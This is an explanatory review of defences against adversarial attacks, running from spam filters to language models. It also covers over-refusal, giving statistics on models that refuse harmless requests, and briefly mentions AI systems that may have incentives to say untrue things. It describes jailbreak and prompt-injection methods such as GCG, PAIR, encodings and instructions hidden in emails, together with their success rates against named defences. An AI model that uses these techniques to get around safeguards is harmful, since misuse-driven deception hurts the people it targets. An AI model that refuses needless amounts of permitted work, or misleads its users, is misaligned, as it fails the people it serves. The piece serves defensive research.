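# Defences against adversarial attacks on text classifiers, applied to language models: content moderation, behaviour monitoring and ethical guardrails

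## What changed when the system under attack began to write text?

An adversarial attack on a text classifier is a deliberate change to a piece of text that makes an automatic filter mislabel it but doesn't change how people read it. Spammers were doing this to email filters by the mid-2000s, and researchers have worked ever since on defences for filters that look for spam, toxic comments or misinformation. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also have to deal with people who probe for weak spots. But language models write text, whereas filters only sort it, and some users use the models to deceive others. How much of the older work still helps depends on which of its assumptions hold for language models.

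### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". Many classifiers first compute a score, and the operator chooses a decision threshold above which text gets the label "spam". The commercial service OOPSpam, for instance, returns a score from 0 to 6, and its vendor recommends treating anything above 3 as spam. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested the service on text messages at that setting. It caught 31.25% of the spam and wrongly flagged 0.53% of the ordinary messages. A lower threshold would catch more of the spam but also wrongly flag more ordinary messages.

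If a spammer changes "Claim your free prize today" to "Claim your fr ee prize today", people can still read the message, but the filter may no longer find the word "free". *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019) explains that a classifier that works with whole words replaces any word outside its vocabulary with a single "unknown" marker, so a small edit can erase the most telling word in the message. Classifiers that read single characters or pieces of words keep some of the surrounding clues, but they also give the attacker more distinct inputs to try, because every added, dropped or swapped letter produces a different one.

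The altered message is an adversarial example, an input deliberately changed so that a model gets it wrong while a person still reads it as before. Mezo, an Android messaging app with a built-in spam filter, caught 89.6% of a set of spam messages in their original form and 47.3% after Salman and colleagues inserted a space into a keyword. They left links, email addresses and phone numbers untouched, as a real spammer would have to, since those must keep working.

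Attackers can also replace whole words or rephrase sentences, but these changes can easily break the condition about human readers. An overview by Shaw, Ansari and Ekin (2025), in *Adversarial natural language processing*, illustrates word-level attacks with a product review in which "terrible" replaces "excellent". A person would also change their verdict on that review, so a classifier that does the same has made no mistake.

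Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the condition a mathematical form. Let x be the original input and x′ the altered one. Then x′ is a valid adversarial example if the model misclassifies it and

D(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where D measures how far apart the two inputs are and ε is the largest change allowed. For images, D can be the biggest change to any single pixel. For text it has to stand in for a human judgement of sameness, which no formula captures well. The bound still makes robustness something a researcher can define: for each input, find the permitted change that does the most damage, then average that damage over all inputs.

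### What the attacker knows

How easily an attacker finds such a change depends on what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has the model's internals, including its parameters (the numbers set by training), and can calculate which edits will move the score most. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at the answers. Some attackers have access between these two extremes, because some services reveal a probability as well as a label, and some limit the number of queries. Salman and colleagues assumed a black-box attacker, which is natural for a spammer facing somebody else's filter. The assumption also fits most people who misuse a commercial chatbot, but not users of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter.

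Security engineers have long held that a defence should not depend on its design staying secret, a rule called Kerckhoffs' principle. Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning, arguing that a defence should hold up even against an attacker who has read its full description. The defender may still keep a small secret, as a cryptographer keeps a key, but only if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot work it out by querying the system.

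An adaptive attacker knows or learns how the defence works and changes the attack to suit. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the attacker builds an adaptive attack after the defender has completely specified the defence. Tests on random inputs are a poor substitute for such an attack. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion inputs. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attacker searches for one deliberately.

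This kind of adaptation also happens outside laboratories, and it can be simple. In 2025, people online were discussing the long dash as a possible sign of machine-written text. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network that asked ChatGPT to leave the dashes out, or apparently removed them by hand before publishing.

### From a label to open-ended text

The US standards agency NIST (2025) divides AI systems into predictive ones, which include classifiers, and generative ones, which include language models. It notes that attackers now try to get around the protections developers build to prevent misuse of generative systems. One such attack is the jailbreak, an input that makes a language model give help its rules forbid. Jailbreaks lack several features that made adversarial examples a tractable problem, although a jailbreak can look like an adversarial example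 with a longer output.

Success became harder to measure when the system under attack began to write text. A researcher can check a spam filter's answer against the correct label, but somebody has to decide whether a language model's free text is harmful. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recount that early studies searched the answers for set phrases, and later ones used another language model as a judge. These judges also make errors. Many implementations count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even when the content is harmless.

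The limit on how far an attacker can change the input also disappears. A spammer has to get a particular message to the reader, so the "same meaning" requirement restricts the changes they can make. Someone attempting a jailbreak only needs a particular kind of answer, so the prompt can be a story, a long conversation or apparent gibberish. In the notation above, the condition D(x, x′) ≤ ε no longer applies, and the search for the worst case covers every possible input. This is a serious loss for defenders, because the best-founded defences for classifiers work by covering inputs close to a known one, and a jailbreak prompt need not be close to any known input.

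Rando and colleagues conclude that the problem has become harder to define, solve and measure. They also report a counterargument that jailbreaks could be the easier problem. The argument is that a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, such as instructions for explosives, whatever the context, whereas an image classifier has to keep recognising guacamole while never mistaking a cat for it. They reply that a user can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions, so it is difficult to define what the model must never output and to check that it never does.

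For deception, the argument fails at an earlier step, because there is hardly any text that a model should never write. An invitation to a conference, for example, is harmless if the conference exists. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that can be innocent or abusive depending on context. In the hacking and phishing cases it investigated, its models refused openly malicious requests, and the operators mostly relied on ordinary ones and probably used the results to do harm elsewhere. Whether a defence can recognise deception from such text at all is a separate, hard question.

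The attacker's position has changed too. A spammer is outside the filter and tries to get a message through it to somebody else. A person who misuses a language model may be an ordinary paying user, with the same right to ask for a translation as anyone else. The victim usually has no contact with the company that runs the model, and the company cannot follow a text once the user has copied it out. But the company does have a continuing relationship with the attacker and a record of earlier requests, which the maker of a spam filter may lack.

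Older filters still matter, because a fraudulent text message has to get past the filter on the recipient's phone whether a person or a model wrote it.

### Deceptive use

Deceptive use means using a language model to make people believe something false. The main forms are phishing, scams, impersonation and covert propaganda, and real operations often mix them.

Phishing is the closest to traditional spam. The attacker poses as a trusted sender to obtain passwords, money or access. One group of Chinese-language accounts that OpenAI banned in 2025 typically generated short, formal emails from an academic, industry or conference persona, then asked for changes of tone or regional vocabulary. More recent operations automate more of the work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, apparently engaged in Russian state espionage, that used automated AI workflows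 to register web domains, send phishing emails and watch for successful break-ins. The human operator intervened mainly to adjust the workflows.

Scams usually take longer and depend on trust. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, very likely based in Cambodia, that ran investment, romance and gambling frauds at the same time. Some operators used dating profiles to win a target's trust before bringing up cryptocurrency or gold trading. Others posed as police and told people to pay fines for invented offences. Based on the scammers' own messages, the network may have been in contact with hundreds of targets. Some messages mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify those losses.

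Covert propaganda, or a covert influence operation, tries to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) links a set of ChatGPT accounts to the promotion of a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute. Of 36 articles investigators sampled from the institute's website, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The operation used ChatGPT mainly for the social media posts that pointed readers to the site. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) exposed two more operations, which relied on fake journalists and another think tank.

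In such cases the model supplies one part of a larger fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the people behind the misuse it describes generally combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and seldom keep to one platform. A company that runs a model may therefore see only a few unremarkable paragraphs of the scheme.

In all of these cases, the deceiver is human. A language model can also mislead its own user without anyone asking it to. *When LLMs Learn to Lie*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes Sebastian Farquhar of Google DeepMind as saying that AI systems "can develop incentives to say untrue things". The term "deceptive use" does not cover this problem, which lies in the model's own conduct.

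### Three places for a defence

Developers can put a defence inside the model, around its text or around the account.

A developer can build a defence into the model by training it to decline certain requests, and the defence then goes wherever the model goes. Rules of this kind are ethical guardrails, a term that covers any rule about what a model may say or do, whether the developer trains it in or enforces it from outside. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 studies, uses "guardrail" only for measures that operate while the model is running. If a model is open-weight, anyone who holds the parameters can train it further and weaken the trained-in rules.

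Separate programs check what goes into the language model and what comes out. One such program, a guard model, is a classifier that marks prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. It descends directly from the spam filter and is also vulnerable to altered inputs. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the language model's internal numbers while the model writes. It belongs in this group too because it leaves the model unchanged.

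Account-level defences use information that no single text contains, such as earlier requests, registration details and reports from other companies. In one of the phishing cases, someone reportedly sent the messages from the email address they had used to open a ChatGPT account. The investigation of the Cambodian network began with a lead from WhatsApp.

Spam filtering has had a similar division for years. Phone operators check the sender and the volume of messages, while apps on the phone check the wording. To test the wording checks alone, Salman and colleagues registered a new SIM card with no sending history, which removed the sender's reputation as a factor. A banned user who opens a new account can get around a check that relies on account history in much the same way.

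### Counting the errors

A check can fail by missing harmful cases or by flagging harmless ones, wherever it is placed. Recall is the share of harmful cases it catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Researchers call it over-refusal when the model itself refuses a harmless request because the request resembles a harmful one.

The counts below follow from rates that Salman and colleagues measured for three freely available spam classifiers, each tested on 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 ordinary ones.

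| Classifier | Spam caught | Spam missed | Recall | Ordinary messages flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| satish860_sms | 4,528 | 472 | 90.56% | 32 | 0.64% |
| wesley_bert | 3,900 | 1,100 | 78.00% | 11 | 0.22% |
| ngadou_bert | 4,495 | 505 | 89.90% | 651 | 13.02% |

The bottom two classifiers have almost the same accuracy, 88.89% and 88.44%, but make different errors. wesley_bert lets through more than twice as much spam as ngadou_bert, while ngadou_bert flags about 59 times as many ordinary messages as wesley_bert.

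Half of the messages in this test were spam. Harmful requests to a chatbot are presumably much rarer, so a larger share of flags would be false alarms. Suppose one message in a thousand is harmful and a check performs as well as satish860_sms. Out of a million messages, it would catch about 906 of the 1,000 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 6,400 harmless ones. Roughly seven in eight flags would be wrong, even though the check flags fewer than 1% of harmless messages.

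Recall on ordinary traffic also tells us little about performance under attack. Researchers measure that with the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. In the Mezo test, 52.7% of the messages with an added space got through, but 10.4% had got through unaltered, so the space accounts for only the difference of 42.3 percentage points.

Attack success rates need even more careful interpretation for language models. Hong and colleagues ran 20 attacks against 11 models and found that a low success rate can result from a model failing to carry out a heavily disguised request, rather than from a stronger safeguard. The automatic judge's verdicts on identical answers also changed with the information it received. In addition, a success rate per attempt understates the danger from anyone who can try again. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance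 of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 64% of the time.

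## Which checks on the input carry over from classifiers to language models?

An input check cleans a prompt, rewords it or decides whether to let it through before the model reads it. Researchers had built several such checks for classifiers, and in 2023 they began to try them on language models. Most of the early trials used one kind of attack, in which a search program attaches a string of characters to a forbidden request and keeps changing the string until the model stops refusing. The best-known program, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), usually produces gibberish, and the checks did well against it. Most of the checks did much worse in tests from 2025 and 2026, which included many attacks that use ordinary sentences, code or ciphers.

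Perplexity filters stop odd-looking strings but not a persuasive request in plain language. The other input checks are often described the same way, which oversimplifies them.

### Text normalisation and spelling correction

Normalisation puts text into a standard form, for example by deleting stray spaces, replacing look-alike symbols with ordinary letters and correcting misspelled words. This suits a spam filter because it restores words that a spammer has disguised. The 2019 work on adversarial misspellings used a word-recognition model to predict the intended words before the classifier received the message. For attacks that swap whole words, Shaw and colleagues describe a counterpart called synonym encoding, which replaces words with synonyms so that the classifier depends less on any particular word.

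A language model rarely needs normalised input, because its training data contains so many misspellings that it can usually interpret "fr ee prize" anyway. The program that screens the prompt may be unable to. Hong and colleagues explain that disguised requests exploit this gap between what a language model can decipher and what a surface-level filter can recognise. Normalisation narrows the gap, so it is most useful in front of a guard model or a word list.

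It narrows the gap only a little. A spelling corrector can repair a split word but cannot undo a cipher or a translation into a rare language. In Hong and colleagues' tests, one attack that hides the request in an encoding succeeded in 94% of attempts against gpt-4.1 and 68% against claude-sonnet-4. Most fixed disguises almost never worked against gpt-5.2.

Another approach is to detect disguised text without trying to undo the disguise. Language models read text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A common word usually has its own token, while a scrambled word breaks into several short ones. *Broken-Token* (2025) uses this difference to filter disguised prompts by counting the characters per token. This takes little computation, but it doesn't catch harmful requests in normal spelling, because their counts are normal.

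Cleaning the text also does not fix a filter's crude rules. Hong and colleagues tested a filter that blanks out words such as "bomb" and "kill" and looks for phrasing typical of refusals. It cut the average attack success rate on six hosted models from 26.6% to 9.9%, but accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions fell by 69 percentage points. Spelling correction would help such a filter find more of its listed words, but would not help it distinguish harmful uses of those words from harmless ones. None of the nine defences in these tests is a spelling corrector, so the separate effect of spelling correction is uncertain. Normalisation carries over partly, as a way to prepare text for another check.

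### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns a very low probability. The idea of detecting altered inputs, instead of trying to classify them correctly, comes from work on image classifiers, where attackers eventually broke the detectors. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tried such a filter on prompts in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*.

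For a prompt X with |X| tokens, a language model estimates the probability p of each token xᵢ from the tokens before it. The logarithm of the perplexity (PPL) is the average of the negative log probabilities:

log PPL(X) = −(1/|X|) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁).

A prompt passes if its perplexity is below a threshold T. The perplexity is 10 if every token has a probability of 1 in 10, and 10,000 if every token has a probability of 1 in 10,000.

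Fluent prose has low perplexity because each word makes the next one easier to predict. GCG selects tokens for their effect on the model's answer, whether or not they fit the words before them, so most of them are improbable and the perplexity is high.

An average over a long prompt can hide a short string of unlikely tokens. If 180 tokens each have a probability of 1 in 10, and 20 tokens of gibberish each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 20. A windowed filter scores short stretches separately, so it would find a ten-token stretch with a perplexity of 10,000.

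Perplexity measures fluency, not meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) illustrates this with scores from GPT-2, an early language model. "This film is good" scores 136.60 and "This film is bad" scores 237.38, but the misspelt "This film is goodd" scores 1,044.97.

Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in their test set, so the filter necessarily let all of those requests through. When they attached GCG strings to the requests, the filter stopped all of them on four models and 99% on a fifth. The windowed version stopped all of them on all five models, but it also flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions. Jain and colleagues considered that too many to reject outright and suggested sending flagged prompts to other defences instead.

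Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind have since tested a perplexity filter on both gibberish and fluent attacks, in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. They studied a related problem, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or calendar entry that an AI assistant reads while working for somebody else. They set the threshold so that the filter would flag 1% of harmless emails. The filter caught 75% of the gibberish attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 68.75% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It caught none of the attacks in natural language. On the later Gemini 2.0, the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time with the filter in place.

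Perplexity filtering partly carries over to language models. It still catches most gibberish with little compute, but it offers no protection against fluent text. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* that a plain GCG string remains easy to detect. Hong and colleagues report only a small benefit from a "perplexity filter", but their filter scores the model's answers, so the result does not apply to prompts.

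### Paraphrasing and retokenising the prompt

Some defences for image classifiers rebuild each image with a generative model to try to remove the attacker's small changes. Jain and colleagues applied this idea to text by having ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before it reached the target model. A good paraphrase keeps the request but drops the exact string the attack depends on.

Paraphrasing prompts with ChatGPT reduced the success rate of GCG on the small open model Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for harmful requests with no attack. The rate fell from 96% to 33% on Guanaco, close to the 31% for requests with no attack. It fell only from 96% to 88% on Alpaca, because Alpaca answered 95% of plain harmful requests anyway. Paraphrasing removes the attack string but leaves the request, which the target model still has to refuse. ChatGPT sometimes declined to paraphrase a harmful prompt,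 which gave some extra protection. But the quality of answers to harmless instructions fell by roughly 10% to 15%, possibly in part because ChatGPT occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewording it.

In newer work, Shi and colleagues found paraphrasing very effective on Gemini 1.5 but only marginally useful on Gemini 2.0. They warn that results for the two versions often conflict, so developers need to repeat such tests for every new model.

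Hong and colleagues tested a similar defence called back-translation. A language model takes the target model's first answer, infers a prompt that could have led to it, and submits that prompt in place of the original. The average attack success rate on six hosted models fell from 26.5% to 4.6%. However, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 78.5 percentage points from 89.2%, and the models followed far fewer detailed instructions. Refusals of harmless open-ended requests rose by only 2.6 points, so the rewriting caused most of the damage, presumably by dropping details that the user had asked for.

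Retokenising is meant to be gentler. It leaves the characters alone and changes how the tokeniser divides them into tokens, so that "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". Jain and colleagues used BPE-dropout, which randomly skips some of the merges that a tokeniser normally makes to build long tokens from short pieces.

Skipping 40% of the merges reduced GCG's success rate from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but did not reduce it on a third model, Falcon. It also raised the success rate of plain harmful requests on Vicuna from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues infer that models refuse less reliably when text is not split into tokens in the usual way. This kind of defence can therefore weaken the safety training it is meant to support.

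A more recent method, spotlighting, also breaks up tokens. Shi and colleagues inserted a special marker after every eight characters of an untrusted email and told the model not to follow any instructions in it. Their experiments indicate that the method works mainly by breaking up the attack's tokens. They expect it to do poorly in Chinese or Japanese, where one character can be a whole word. Like paraphrasing, it worked well on Gemini 1.5 but only marginally on Gemini 2.0. It is also hard to use against misuse by the user, because the operator cannot tell the model to ignore instructions from the person it is supposed to help.

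Paraphrasing partly carries over, although back-translation does too much damage for a general chatbot. Retokenising does not carry over as a defence against a malicious user, because it left about half of the 2023 attacks working and made some harmful requests that contained no attack more successful.

### Randomised smoothing, from SAFER to SmoothLLM

Randomised smoothing runs a model on many randomly altered copies of an input and combines the results. A change that fools the model on one exact input may have no effect on most of the copies.

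*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) protects text classifiers against synonym swaps. It makes many altered copies of a text, replacing each word with a random choice from a set of up to 100 related words. Let g(X, c) be the probability that an altered copy of text X receives label c. The smoothed classifier returns the label with the highest g.

SAFER can also certify a result, which means proving that no swap from a fixed synonym table will change the label. The proof relies on the fact that a word and its synonym have similar sets of related words. Random copies of the original text and of the attacker's version therefore look much alike. Ye and colleagues use the overlap to calculate a limit, q_X, on how far any permitted swap can move g. The correct label y is safe if its lead over the strongest rival, y_B, is large enough:

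g(X, y) − g(X, y_B) > 2q_X.

If 90% of copies receive the correct label and 10% the rival label, for example, the result is certain for any q_X below 0.4.

The classifier BERT correctly labelled 91% of film reviews as positive or negative, but only 20.1% under a synonym attack. With SAFER, Ye and colleagues could certify 87.35% of the reviews. On Amazon reviews, with a smaller model, they could certify only 24.92%. The certificate also covers only words in the synonym table.

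*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapts smoothing to language models. The method makes several copies of the prompt and changes a small percentage of the characters in each. The language model answers every copy, and a judge labels each answer as jailbroken or not. The method then returns one of the answers with the majority label.

Voting helps only if the alterations usually work. Let α be the probability that altering one copy disrupts the attack. If the copies are independent and N is odd, the vote is right with probability

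Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = (N + 1)/2 to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With 11 copies, at least six have to disrupt the attack. If α is 0.8, the vote is right 98.8% of the time. If α is 0.4, it is right only 24.7% of the time, which is worse than using a single altered copy.

A high average α can also be misleading. Suppose three quarters of attacks are always disrupted by alteration, but each of the rest is disrupted only 20% of the time. The average is again 0.8, yet the vote is right for only about 75% of attacks.

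Changing about a tenth of the characters in a GCG string was often enough to make it fail. With more than six perturbed copies of each prompt, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. Robey and colleagues also derived a guarantee, but it assumes that an attack fails whenever at least k of its characters change. SAFER's guarantee assumes only a limit on which words the attacker can use.

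SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model writes and revises fluent prompts. It roughly halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it did much better on GPT-3.5. Across four models, it reduced the success rate by 60%. A perplexity filter, the next best defence in the comparison, reduced it by 32%, and deleting every word missing from a dictionary did no better. SmoothLLM also affected ordinary use. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

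*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) calls this a poor trade-off and proposes alterations that preserve meaning. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that SmoothLLM works better with a guard model as judge than with a search for set phrases, but this requires an additional model and about ten runs.

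Hong and colleagues' 2026 tests were much less favourable to SmoothLLM, which reduced average attack success only from 26.5% to 22.8% on six hosted models and from 37.9% to 30.5% on five open ones. The 16 attacks on the hosted models did not include GCG, which needs access to a model's internals. In 6.7% of cases on the hosted models, the answer to a prompt was safe without SmoothLLM but harmful with it. SmoothLLM was also the slowest defence, at 104.4 seconds per run.

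JailGuard, a related method, compares the model's answers to altered copies of the input and raises an alarm when they differ too much. It reduced the attack success rate on the hosted models from 26.6% to 16.5%, but it also increased refusals of harmless open-ended requests by 26.4 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of detectors helps to explain SmoothLLM's limits. They say it covers attacks that set a model's helpfulness against its safety rules, but not attacks that use a format that barely appeared in safety training, such as an encoding. Smoothing carries over partly, but SAFER's certificate does not carry over, because nobody can list every change an attacker might make.

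### Erase-and-check and its certificate

In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) introduce erase-and-check, a defence that gives a different guarantee. They wanted it to hold against future attacks, since a program called AutoDAN was already getting past perplexity filters with natural-looking text. Erase-and-check uses a safety filter that labels text as harmful or safe. It removes tokens from the prompt in many different ways, then runs the filter on the full prompt and every shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, erase-and-check rejects the prompt.

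Suppose the filter flags a harmful request P, and an attacker adds three tokens to it. If erase-and-check tries every way of removing up to three tokens, one of the shortened versions will be P itself, and the filter will flag it regardless of which tokens the attacker added or how they found them. For any chosen limit d, the certificate therefore guarantees that if the filter flags P, erase-and-check will also flag P with up to d tokens added in the positions it covers.

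The filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests is therefore also a guaranteed minimum for the attacked versions. This rate was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 test prompts with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task. The certificate does not cover requests that the filter misses in their plain form, or attackers who add more than d tokens or rewrite the request.

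The cost depends on where the added tokens might be. Take a 30-token prompt and a limit of three:

| Possible position of the added tokens | Texts to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 4 |
| In one unbroken block anywhere | 88 |
| Scattered anywhere | 4,526 |

The last figure is the sum of one full prompt, 30 versions with one token erased, 435 with two erased and 4,060 with three erased. Erasing up to six tokens brings the total to 768,212. In Kumar and colleagues' tests of scattered tokens, DistilBERT averaged 0.32 seconds per prompt with up to two tokens erased, 4.59 seconds with up to four and 28.11 seconds with up to six.

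Each additional check adds another chance of a false alarm. If each of 4,526 checks had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless prompt, the program would reject almost 99% of harmless prompts. However, real errors on nearly identical texts are not independent. Kumar and colleagues had also trained DistilBERT on shortened versions of safe prompts, and it passed 99.2% of safe prompts with up to six tokens erased. Llama 2, which had no such training, lost accuracy on safe prompts faster as the number of checks grew.

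A faster version checks a random 30% of the shortened texts. It caught more than 90% of GCG attacks at the end of a prompt in less than 0.03 seconds, but it offers no certified guarantee.

Robey and colleagues considered the full erase-and-check method impractical for most jailbreaks because the computation it needs grows with the length of the prompt. Himabindu Lakkaraju, one of its developers, acknowledged in Communications of the ACM in 2025 that its scalability is limited. Hong and colleagues include erase-and-check in their survey but not among the nine defences they tested, so their comparison gives no current success rate for it. Certified checking partly carries over to language models. Its guarantee is sound, but the method is practical mainly when the attacker adds a short block of text to a request that the filter already detects.

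### Do the checks stop only odd-looking text?

If that explanation were right, every check would stop gibberish attacks and miss fluent ones. Shi and colleagues' results for Gemini 1.5 Flash offer a test, because they cover one gibberish attack and two fluent ones. None of the attacks was adapted to the defences.

| Defence | Gibberish attack | First fluent attack (Actor Critic) | Second fluent attack (TAP) |
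|---|---|---|---|
| None: attack success rate | 84.4% | 97.6% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing: attack success rate | 0% | 1% | 40% |
| Spotlighting: attack success rate | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Perplexity filter: share of attacks caught | 75% | 0% | 0% |

The perplexity filter behaved exactly as the simple explanation predicts. Contrary to that explanation, paraphrasing almost eliminated one fluent attack and halved the success of the other. Spotlighting stopped nearly all attacks of both kinds, but the model often returned an empty answer instead of a useful one. SmoothLLM's partial success against PAIR is also evidence against the simple explanation.

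A fluent prompt can be as fragile as gibberish if a program has tuned its wording to a particular model. Paraphrasing and smoothing disrupt exact wording, whether or not it looks strange. This explanation would also fit the weaker results for paraphrasing on Gemini 2.0, since a more capable model may still recognise a reworded instruction.

Most requests for deceptive text don't depend on exact wording. A request for an email inviting people to a non-existent conference, for example, is correctly spelled and has low perplexity. If the request is paraphrased or a few letters are changed, it is still a request for the same email. Erase-and-check removes some words and finds nothing harmful in the rest, because even the full request looks harmless.

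Stricter filters would mainly create problems for honest users. Zhang and colleagues found that detectors often flag harmless questions because of the words they contain, such as a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods to watch for. The false invitation, however, contains no suspicious words.

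## How are ethical guardrails trained into a model, and does adversarial training make them hold?

If an input check lets a prompt through, the outcome depends on how the language model responds. Developers train their models to decline some requests and to limit their help with others. Attackers soon found ways around this, and developers responded with adversarial training, in which they attack the model during training and teach it to respond correctly anyway. The method comes from work on image classifiers, and it has made language models much harder to jailbreak. But it can only teach a model to keep to limits that someone has already defined, and those limits are hard to define for requests that could be honest or dishonest.

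### From a written rule to trained behaviour

Before any safety training, a language model continues whatever text it is given, and it may continue a request for a scam letter as readily as any other. Developers first change this through supervised fine-tuning, using examples that pair a request with the answer they want, such as a polite refusal to write the letter. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the refusal more probable after that request and similar ones. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring program called a reward model rates them, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. The reward model is often trained on people's comparisons of pairs of answers.

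Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. Constitutional training, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces many of them with a written list of principles. A language model criticises and compares answers against the principles, and its judgements provide the scores. OpenAI has used a related method that splits a policy into separate clauses and scores each answer against them. With either method, developers can revise a rule by rewriting a sentence, but they must then retrain the model.

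Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its reasoning models o1 and o3, teaches a model to consult the rule itself, whereas the methods above teach it only which answers score well. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. Developers attach the relevant policy to a prompt and tell a reasoning model to consult it before answering. They record the model's reasoning and answer, and a second model discards examples whose answers break the policy. They then train the model on the original prompt without the policy, using the recorded reasoning and answer as the target. The model learns to recall the policy and apply it to similar requests.

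In all of OpenAI's earlier safety training, the model had to either comply or refuse, and its choice depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Yuan and colleagues give the example of two prompts that asked o3 for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge remotely. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one.

### Over-refusal

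A model that reacts to wording will also refuse harmless requests that sound harmful. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured this in 21 open-weight models, using more than 7.1 million answers to prompts from four public test sets. Two of the models also sorted the answers into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers. The table shows results for five of the models on OR-Bench, a test set with many harmless requests that look unsafe.

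| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across the 21 models, the rates of over-refusal and unsafe answers had almost no correlation (r = −0.032), which suggests that a safer model need not refuse more. Airavata did badly on both measures and Qwen did well on both. The two judges agreed closely about over-refusal but much less about which answers were unsafe, so the unsafe-answer rates in the right-hand column are less certain. Most of the models are small and a year or more old.

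Many of the wrongly refused prompts concerned persuasion, political disagreement or other sensitive subjects. Llama-3-8B, for example, declined to help with a website for debatable content that focused on freedom of speech. People who work in advertising, campaigning or fraud prevention presumably get these refusals more often than most, because their ordinary requests use many of the same words as deceptive ones.

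Models that reason before they answer have the same problem. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares several safety training methods on 500 ordinary instructions and a set of harmful requests. R2D made models refuse most of the harmful requests, but often many of the ordinary ones too. SafeChain caused fewer needless refusals but gave limited protection. The paper's own method trains the model to decide whether a request is safe before it starts its written reasoning. This balanced the two goals better, but still caused a noticeable number of needless refusals in some settings.

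### Safe partial answers

OpenAI responded to both problems by training models to give as much help as is safe. Yuan and colleagues taught models to choose between a direct answer, a refusal that offers alternatives, and a "safe completion", which gives general guidance without details that somebody could use to do harm.

During reinforcement learning, each answer receives a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

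r = h · s.

Suppose a user asks how car thieves operate. A detailed manual might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A broad overview of well-known methods might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. These invented numbers illustrate why training with this reward moves a model away from both extremes. The helpfulness score also credits indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal or a lawful alternative.

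OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to match. Under the old policy, the model's response depended on whether the user seemed to want advice on breaking the law. It now depends on whether the answer would make harm materially easier. The model should still refuse a user who states a harmful purpose, even if the request is for general information.

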